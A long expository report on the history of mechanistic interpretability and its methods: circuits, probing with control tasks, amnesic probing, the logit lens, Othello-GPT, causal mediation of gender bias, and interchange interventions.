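# Circuits interpretability and its exchanges with NLP probing, causal mediation, model editing and causal scrubbing

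## Two research communities before 2021

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network do and how they affect one another to produce its outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic steps. An automatic training procedure sets the constants in those steps, known as weights, so the engineers who build a network do not know in advance how it will recognise a dog or finish a sentence. Over the past decade, several groups of researchers have tried to work this out after training. They have come to test their explanations in much the same way, by changing something inside the network while it runs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

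Chris Olah's team at OpenAI began by studying image models, and Olah and several colleagues later continued the work on language models at Anthropic, another AI company. This report calls that line of research the "circuits lineage". Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that builds and studies software for human language, were analysing the insides of networks from about 2016, and some later borrowed methods from the statistics of cause and effect. Others learned to edit single facts in a language model. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, devised a test called causal scrubbing. All these groups now run very similar experiments, and their members have argued in public over who had which idea first.

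### The parts of a network and three ways to examine them

To continue the words "The keys to the cabinet" grammatically, a language model should predict "are", although the nearest noun is singular. The model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes many more numbers to make its prediction. Each number it computes for a particular input is called an activation. Activations vary with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

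The computation runs in layers, stages that follow one another. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer holds two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between words: at each position it computes a set of proportions over the words so far and adds up information from them in those proportions. At "cabinet", one head might draw mostly on "keys" and bring across the fact that the subject is plural. After the heads comes a small feed-forward network, made of units called neurons, which works on each position separately. Neither kind of component overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector for that position, the residual stream:

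stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the feed-forward network

The model uses the final value of the stream at the last word to compute a probability for every possible next word. Suppose it gives "are" 80% and "is" 10% (all figures in this example are invented).

A researcher can train a probe to test whether the model encodes a subject as singular or plural. She runs thousands of sentences through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict which it is from the recordings alone. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it.

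Ablation tests whether the model uses a head's output. The researcher replaces that output with zero, its average over many sentences, or its value on another sentence. If the probability of "are" then drops from 80% to 40%, the head mattered for this prediction, though the drop alone does not show what the head contributed.

She can use activation patching (patching for short) for that. She runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and stores the head's output. Then she runs it on "The keys to the cabinet", replaces the head's output with the stored one, and lets the model compute everything downstream as usual. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the head carries all or much of the information about the subject's number. Because the two inputs differ only in that number, the result is much easier to interpret than that of an ablation.

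### The circuits programme

Circuits research began with image classifiers rather than language models, and it did not initially use patching. In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al.) set out a programme for studying these classifiers at the level of individual neurons and weights. The essay opened a series in the online journal Distill. Distill's introduction to the series proposed going through InceptionV1, a well-known image model with around 10,000 neurons, neuron by neuron until the neurons and their connections made sense.

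InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small pattern of weights at every location in the image. The neuron takes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Olah and colleagues made three claims about such networks.

The first claim is that features are the basic unit of a neural network. They define a feature as a scalar function of the input. It corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a linear combination of the layer's neurons, and often a single neuron is enough. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is any subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. (Later writers use the word more narrowly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for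 a given task.) The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called all three of its claims speculative and acknowledged that others had suggested versions of the first and third. As a caution, it noted that Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839 and that his third, on how cells form, was badly wrong.

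Their most thoroughly studied example is a family of curve detectors, neurons in the early layer mixed3b that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied ten of them, focusing on one, 3b:379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The neuron's activation cleanly separated these groups. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above average.

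When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images on which the neuron misfires, and supported this with visualisations that showed faint curves Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but 45% is a large share to attribute to errors and noise for a neuron that is supposed to have no meaningful second function.

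The programme was distinctive in explaining how a network builds a neuron's response, as well as what the neuron responds to. The curve detectors in mixed3b take much of their input from cruder curve detectors one layer earlier. The connection between an early detector and a later one is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two detectors share an orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point where a longer curve would pass. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points, and the whole pattern rotates with the preferred orientation. Anyone can check this interpretation against the weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred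 from the trained network. Across a range of radii and orientations, their artificial neurons behaved approximately like the trained ones.

Intervention on a model's internals later became the standard of evidence. *Zoom In* makes causal claims, but supports them differently. Olah and colleagues generated images by adjusting pixels until a curve detector fired strongly, obtained curves every time, and argued that this establishes a causal link. It establishes a link from the image to the neuron, but doesn't show what the neuron does for the rest of the network. For that, the essay relies mainly on reading the weights to later layers. Olah and colleagues knew of a stronger test, which is whether someone who understands a circuit can predict the effect of editing its weights. They left that experiment to a future article for a more elaborate circuit, which combines left-facing and right-facing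 dog heads.

*Zoom In* also acknowledges that its evidence for universality is anecdotal. Curve detectors and one other simple feature had turned up in several image models, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. Another gap was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper calls such neurons polysemantic and describes them as a major obstacle, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. It suggests that the network may pack in more features than it has neurons, which it calls superposition. This problem shaped much of the later circuits research. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few learned directions, to the same early layers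 of InceptionV1. At least some of the neurons that had defied interpretation were found to help represent interpretable features.

### Where the word "mechanistic" came from

In 2020 an interpretability researcher in computer vision most likely worked on saliency maps, which colour the pixels of an image by their importance to the network's answer. In the simplest version, the researcher computes how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and brightens the pixels with the largest effect. The map often looks convincing, with the dog bright and the grass dark, but it doesn't show the steps by which the network gets from the pixels to its answer.

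By then, doubts about the method had been growing. Adebayo and colleagues reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some kinds of map barely changed when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Because these maps depend so little on the trained weights, they can hardly explain what the network has learned.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) credits Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability", traces the term's first public use to the Distill series, and quotes his explanation from posts he wrote in 2024. By his account, shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had lost patience with saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Unlike saliency maps, his work aimed to explain how a network's weights map to algorithms, and he wanted a term that would persuade such sceptics to take a second look. His recollection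 comes several years after the event, but it is consistent with a note on contributions at the end of *Zoom In*, which dates his first attempts to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018, the year of the Adebayo paper.

Olah therefore chose the word to contrast circuits with a method in computer vision. Nothing in his account suggests that he also meant to distinguish circuits from the analysis of language models, where a few researchers already spoke of a network's "mechanisms", though many people later read the word that way.

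### NLP interpretability and BlackboxNLP

In NLP the questions came from linguistics. Older language systems relied on properties that engineers had specified by hand, such as parts of speech and syntactic categories. Neural networks worked better without them, so researchers asked whether the networks had learned the same categories on their own. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces this question to Jeffrey Elman, who trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences around 1990. These networks read a sentence word by word and carry forward a summary called the hidden state. Elman clustered words by their hidden states and recovered lexical categories. He also projected the states onto dimensions that tracked properties such as grammatical number. This is close to the idea in *Zoom In*, published some thirty years later, that features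 are directions.

The modern work started around 2016, again with recurrent networks. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested whether such networks make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", and found that they handled many common cases but needed direct supervision for the harder ones. Probes became the most common tool, and researchers used them to recover a good deal of syntax from hidden states. Researchers also studied single neurons. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI reported a unit in a language model that tracked whether a product review was favourable.

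The field got a meeting place in the autumn of 2018, when Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes the workshop, which received 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. The organisers wanted participants to draw on psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as machine learning. Much of the programme dealt with changes to a network's input or with what a classifier could decode from its activations. Two papers already examined attention heads in transformer translation systems and tried to derive syntactic trees from them.

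The best paper award went to Giulianelli and colleagues, who trained probes to read grammatical number from the hidden state of a recurrent language model. When a probe got the number wrong, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that would have made the probe more accurate, then let the model continue with the sentence. This improved the model's choice of verb form. The method is an intervention on activations with a measured effect on behaviour, though it is neither ablation nor patching, and it appeared more than a year before *Zoom In*. Such work was unusual, as Belinkov and Glass observed that most analysis in the field measured correlation. They cited the Giulianelli paper as some headway on causation and suggested that methods from causal inference might help.

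The wider field soon recognized this work. In 2020, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added a track for the interpretation and analysis of models to its annual meeting, the leading conference in NLP. ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) list it as one of four new tracks, added because understanding the best-performing models had become critical. According to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics*, the track drew 95 submissions and accepted 29. Its acceptance rate of 30.5% was well inside the conference's range of 17.9% to 41.7%. This was a marked change for researchers who, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recall, had often struggled to find an audience.

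### Why the two groups seldom met

In the spring and summer of 2020, two communities were studying the internals of neural networks. In hindsight their ideas clearly overlapped, but there was less reason to notice this at the time. A paper on verb agreement in a recurrent network was of no obvious help to someone studying curve detectors in InceptionV1, or vice versa. Their questions also differed, since an NLP researcher typically began with a property that linguists had already defined and asked whether the network encoded it, while Olah's team began with a neuron and asked what it was for.

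The two communities also published in different places. NLP researchers wrote for peer-reviewed conferences and workshops. The circuits articles appeared in Distill as early-stage exploratory work, on topics that Distill described as small and unusual for a machine learning paper, and were discussed in an open channel on Slack. By January 2021 that Slack had more than 600 members, roughly the number who had signed up for the first BlackboxNLP workshop. Circuits researchers sought advice outside machine learning from neuroscientists, whom they thank at length in *Zoom In* for criticism of their methods.

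Machine learning as a whole did little to bring the groups together. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading general machine learning conference, referred to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as to any ACL conference. Vision was treated as core machine learning and language as an application, so a vision researcher could follow the main conferences closely and still see little of the work on language. Belinkov and Glass remark that NLP, by contrast, had adapted many of its visualisation methods from vision, but these were largely saliency methods, an approach from which Olah was trying to distance himself.

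Saphra and Wiegreffe are the main historians of this separation, and Saphra was herself a participant, with work at the first BlackboxNLP. They nonetheless consider the circuits approach new and important within computer vision. In their account, the trouble began when it moved into language, where others were already pursuing similar aims. Their slides date that move to December 2021, when the circuits researchers, by then at Anthropic, published their first work on transformers.

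## Probing classifiers and the question of what a probe shows (2016–2023)

When circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had been using probes for about five years and had spent the last two arguing over what a successful probe proves. The debate led to better controls and convinced many of them that a probe's result needs an intervention to back it up, a view that circuits researchers came to share.

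### How researchers train and read a probe

To predict a word's part of speech, the simplest kind of probe takes the word's activation vector h at one layer and computes

tag probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training on words with known tags adjusts only A and b, not the model. The probe is called linear because each score is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. A non-linear probe puts a small neural network between the activations and the scores, so it can also detect properties that the model encodes non-linearly.

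In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing in NLP to two 2015 studies of word vectors. Several groups soon applied the method to hidden states, and Alain and Bengio independently proposed the same idea for computer vision in 2016.

One influential early result concerned the grammar of whole sentences. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree in which each word links to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", "keys" is one link from "rust", while "cabinet" is at least two links away although it stands right beside it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that would make distances between activations match distances in the tree:

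‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

They also looked for a matrix that would make the squared length of each word's vector match the word's depth in the tree. Such matrices existed for ELMo, a recurrent language model, and for BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words, but not for the baselines. Neither model's training task involved trees, so the result suggested that both had learned a good deal of syntax from text alone.

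### Control tasks

A probe could label parts of speech with 97% accuracy even if the model had computed nothing about grammar. If the probe is large enough and has enough training data, it could learn the tags itself from any activations that identify the words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For each distinct word they drew one of 45 tags at random and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred, so that "cabinet" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. They then defined

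selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task is therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not help on this task. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word depends, the probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

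Selectivity can also change the conclusion of an experiment. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer from the difference in selectivity that the probe relied much less on word identity in the trained layer, and so must have found something closer to grammar. Accuracy alone might have suggested that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech.

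Two replies in 2020 drew on information theory. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. They also argued that anyone measuring how much information the activations hold should use the most powerful probe available, since a weak one will miss some of it. But a network cannot add information about a sentence's grammar that was not already in the sentence, so on this view the interesting question is how easily a probe can extract the information. As a control, they suggested comparing the information in the activations with what remains after a fixed function discards some of it. According to Belinkov, later work showed that this criterion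 and selectivity are almost equivalent.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured ease of extraction directly. Their measure is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The length of this message depends on both the probe's complexity and how often it errs, so a probe that memorises random tags needs a long message. They tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a low-selectivity probe and reported that their measure did not require the tuning that selectivity did.

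The reasoning behind control tasks also has a gap, since it attributes success on random labels to the probe alone, when activations that make words easy to identify can help as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this point with a method that prompts the language model itself for the answer. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper indicated that the method could learn little by itself.

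Mechanistic interpretability researchers have nonetheless adopted control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field for AI safety, covers them along with selectivity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to probes that predict whether patching a hidden state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Researchers have also worried that some causal methods are too powerful, a concern originally raised about probes.

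### Amnesic probing

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still detect the property in the models' activations.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, then projected out every direction the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what was left, until a probe could do little better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting activations to the layer that predicts words. Because removing any directions might hurt prediction,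 they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

The table gives their results for BERT's final layer, with the word to be predicted left visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
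| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's predictions depend on parts of speech. When information about them was removed, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences with "rotate", "say" and "final". A probe finds phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% it could get by guessing, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

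Elazar and colleagues' evidence that dependency information is important to BERT is much weaker than they suggest. To remove this information, they had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. When they hid the target word, as in BERT's training, both kinds of deletion left the same accuracy, 4.67%, which by their own criterion is no evidence that BERT uses the information.

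The result on phrase boundaries also has limits. With the target word hidden, removing boundary information lowered accuracy by about a point, slightly more than random deletion did, and removing it from the middle layers lowered accuracy further. BERT may well use this information in earlier layers and no longer use it by the last. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may remove correlated properties too.

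Giulianelli and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2018, when they improved a network's verb agreement by nudging its hidden state. Both findings can be right because they concern different properties in different models. Models use some of the information that probes find, but not all of it. Belinkov discussed the two results together in his review, published in a journal in 2022. He concluded that a probe with good controls can show how extractable a property is, but that an intervention is needed to show that a model uses it. He also noted that researchers must decide in advance what to probe for. Others later tried to avoid this restriction with sparse autoencoders, which need no labels.

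### The logit lens

Belinkov recommended methods without trained parameters where possible, because they avoid some of the doubts about what a probe has learned. One such method had appeared in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The post described an observation about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that nostalgebraist had not seen elsewhere.

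GPT-2 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying the final value of the residual stream by a fixed matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for each of 50,257 possible tokens. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers. It is in effect a linear probe with 50,257 classes, whose weights the model already contains.

The intermediate predictions often made sense. After "GPT-3, an", some layers ranked "enormous" or "massive" first. After "model with 175", one layer ranked "million" first, but the model's final prediction was a comma, which was wrong. The final answer often ranked near the top by the middle layers. But when a passage repeated a phrase ending in the rare word "plasma", the second "plasma" ranked first only in the very last layers.

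The lens works because each layer adds to the stream, so directions in the stream tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could perform the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, in which case the lens would show nonsense. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found a similar failure in practice when the lens did not produce plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. To fix this, they trained a linear map plus a constant for each layer, which reintroduced trained probes. They then used causal experiments to check that their lens relied on features similar to those the model uses.

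### Othello-GPT

The two traditions met most directly in work on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model trained only to predict sequences forms an internal representation of the process that produces them. They trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap between their own. The model never saw the board or the rules, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. It did almost as well when trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which rules out simple memorisation.

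Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Testing on the untrained network works much like a control task, because it shows that the larger probe could not work out the board from traces of the moves alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in a non-linear form.

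They cited Belinkov's recommendation as their reason for intervening. To flip a disc in the model's representation, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the altered board. They had to repeat this at each layer from the fourth onwards, since later layers would otherwise draw on unaltered information. If the new board allowed N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without intervention to 0.12 with it, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. This is strong evidence that the model uses the representation.

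In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, a co-author of Anthropic's first paper on transformer circuits, worked with Lee and Wattenberg to relabel the discs on the board as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% with black and white.

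To name a disc's colour, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and reverse its answer if either one changes. This explains the gap, because a probe with a hidden layer can compute that combination and a weighted sum of the two cannot. Li and colleagues' larger probe was probably combining the two itself, a mild case of the problem that worried Hewitt and Liang. Li and colleagues' interventions still succeeded, so passing a causal test had not shown that they had described the representation in its simplest form.

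The linear description made intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a single addition to the residual stream at each layer, using the "mine" or "yours" direction for the chosen square. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the older method. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors compared with 0.11.

It also allowed them to ask how the model computes the board, as circuits researchers had done with curve detectors. Attention heads in the first layer broadcast which moves the players have made. Nanda and colleagues used the weights to calculate the vector these heads write to the residual stream for each move, and found that it points almost directly away from the "empty" direction for that square. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the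 "mine" and "yours" description.

This account of the model is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues applied the linear probe and the logit lens at every layer and found that, late in the game, the full list of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions, so the model was using it, but they suspect that a simpler circuit also contributes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and reported in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features.

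Li and colleagues had supplied the model and its weights, the evidence that it tracks the board, and the intervention test that Nanda and colleagues reused. Nanda contributed the relative labels and showed that adding vectors was enough to intervene. Andrew Lee ran all the experiments in the second paper and found the late-game anomaly. The two sides were not entirely separate, since Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers and had also worked with Anthropic's team on superposition. Nanda and colleagues thank Olah for pointing out what their result meant for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. They credit that hypothesis to a 2013 NLP paper by Mikolov and colleagues. In an appendix, they discuss the probing debate, citing Belinkov, Giulianelli and Pimentel, and offer Othello-GPT as evidence for linear probes, which some NLP researchers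 had considered too weak.

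## Causal mediation and interchange interventions in NLP (2018–2021)

When the first Othello-GPT paper appeared in 2022, NLP researchers had spent four years developing ways to test claims about a network by changing its activations. They began by using probes to edit activations, and later adopted causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring causal effects. By 2021 some were comparing a network's response to an edit with the response of an algorithm they had specified in advance.

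### Editing activations with a probe

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) combined probing with intervention to study verb agreement in an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries two vectors from word to word in each layer, a hidden state and a memory cell. In sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb form, probes for grammatical number were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. The model seemed to store the subject's number badly from the start, so Giulianelli and colleagues intervened at the subject.

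They nudged each vector h at the subject in the direction that reduced the probe's error E fastest:

h′ = h − 0.5 × ∂E/∂h

After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the model had slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests". With the edit, it clearly preferred "suggests".

The edit raised the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The nonsense sentences are better evidence because the model got 18 more of 369 right, compared with only three more of 41 natural sentences. The edit also made probes more accurate on later words, including probes on parts of the network that the researchers had not edited.

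Since the edit relied on the correct answer, it doesn't show that the model could have fixed its own mistakes. A gradient step can also produce a vector that no real sentence would, and a network's response to such a vector may reveal little about how it normally works. Copying in a vector from a different sentence at least guarantees that the network can produce it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

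Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a chosen intermediate variable. NLP researchers adopted the definitions of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a drug that can cause headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease being treated. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through aspirin, the mediator.

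Let x stand for taking the drug and x* for not taking it. Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes when treated, and Z(x*) the amount when untreated. Y(x, z) is the outcome under treatment x with aspirin intake z, and E denotes the average over patients. Then

total effect = E[Y(x, Z(x))] − E[Y(x\*, Z(x\*))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(x, Z(x\*))] − E[Y(x\*, Z(x\*))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(x\*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x\*, Z(x\*))]

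For the direct effect, each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he would have without the drug. For the indirect effect, each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have with it.

Pearl showed that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. In one of his examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing. The total effect is then a full recovery, yet the direct and indirect effects are both zero, because the direct effect is that of the drug without aspirin and the indirect effect is that of aspirin without the drug.

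Indirect effects are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. But a researcher can run a neural network on both the original and the changed input, then measure an indirect effect using a method now called activation patching. Researchers disagree over who deserves credit for the method.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models, mainly GPT-2. Belinkov, a co-author, had suggested with Glass two years earlier that causal inference might help the field.

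To study neurons, they wrote 17 templates and filled them with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". They measured bias as a ratio:

y = probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun / probability of the stereotypical pronoun

In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", y rose to 13.1. They defined each effect as a proportional change in y, so here

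total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

On this scale, an effect of 1 means that the ratio doubled. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the prompt "The nurse said that" but set the neuron, at the word "nurse", to its value for "man". To measure its direct effect, they changed the prompt to "The man said that" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

The average total effect was 112 for the small version of GPT-2 and 225 for the largest. With random weights it was 0.12, so the effect comes from training. The total effect includes the correct preference for "he" after "man" as well as bias. A model that considered "he" and "she" equally likely after "nurse" would start from a ratio of 1. If its ratio after "man" were still 13.1, its total effect would be about 12.

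To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. The continuation "was caring" after "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests the farmer. Each head's attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier word. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and patched these weights at the pronoun. The patch changes where the head gets its information, but not the information available at each word.

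The total effects were far smaller here, at 0.25 for the small model and 1.05 for the largest. Vig and colleagues calculated these figures after dropping the examples with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. On the full set, the averages were lower, at 0.12 and 0.66.

Their best-known finding is that they needed only a few components to reproduce the effects. In the small model, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads they selected were in layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all the neurons.

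Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the overall figure is partly the result of positive and negative effects cancelling out. A few heads chosen for their large positive effects can therefore match that figure without accounting for what all the heads do. The result for neurons has a simpler partial explanation. More than half of the selected neurons were in the first hidden layer or the embedding, the vector that encodes the word itself, and patching the embedding is close to changing the input from "nurse" to "man".

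Vig and colleagues also asked whether components work together. The heads' individual effects added up to roughly their joint effect, with a gap of at most 11.3%. But the neurons' individual effects in the small model added up to 4.0, while patching all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects. Their measure probably accounts for some of the difference. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, which counts as an effect of 3 even if neither depends on the other. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice of measure.

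Two other models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, showed a similar concentration in a few heads. A large version of BERT showed it only with some methods of scoring the possible continuations.

Vig and colleagues looked at where the strongest heads attended to find out what those heads were doing. One head in layer 5 attended directly to the stereotypical person, and another in layer 4 attended to the other person. Vig had linked the layer 5 head to pronouns a year earlier by inspecting its attention patterns. Mediation analysis confirmed that the head mattered, but the explanation of its role still came from inspecting its attention. Other researchers later adapted mediation analysis, under the name causal tracing, to search for where a model stores facts.

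### Interchange interventions

A large indirect effect shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender but also removes the profession, and a neuron might respond to either change.

At the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, which tests whether a network is running a particular algorithm by using what they called an interchange intervention. The researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be running and proposes where in the network one of its variables is stored. She patches that site with its value from another input and makes the matching change in the algorithm. If she is right, the network and the algorithm should then give the same output.

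Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone claims that a certain site holds the sum of the first two numbers and that the network then adds the third. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input, which the network is processing, and (4, 5, 7) as the source input, which supplies the patch. The source's first two numbers add up to 9, and the base's third number is 3, so the patched network should output 12. That is the correct answer for neither input. Other accounts of the site predict different outputs:

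| What the site holds | Output after patching |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 16 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

A single pair of inputs can fail to distinguish two accounts, so a researcher needs to test many pairs. Geiger and colleagues' illustration uses (4, 5, 6) as the source, for which the first two accounts in the table both predict 12. The two predictions match whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount, which happens in 6.7% of all pairs of single-digit inputs.

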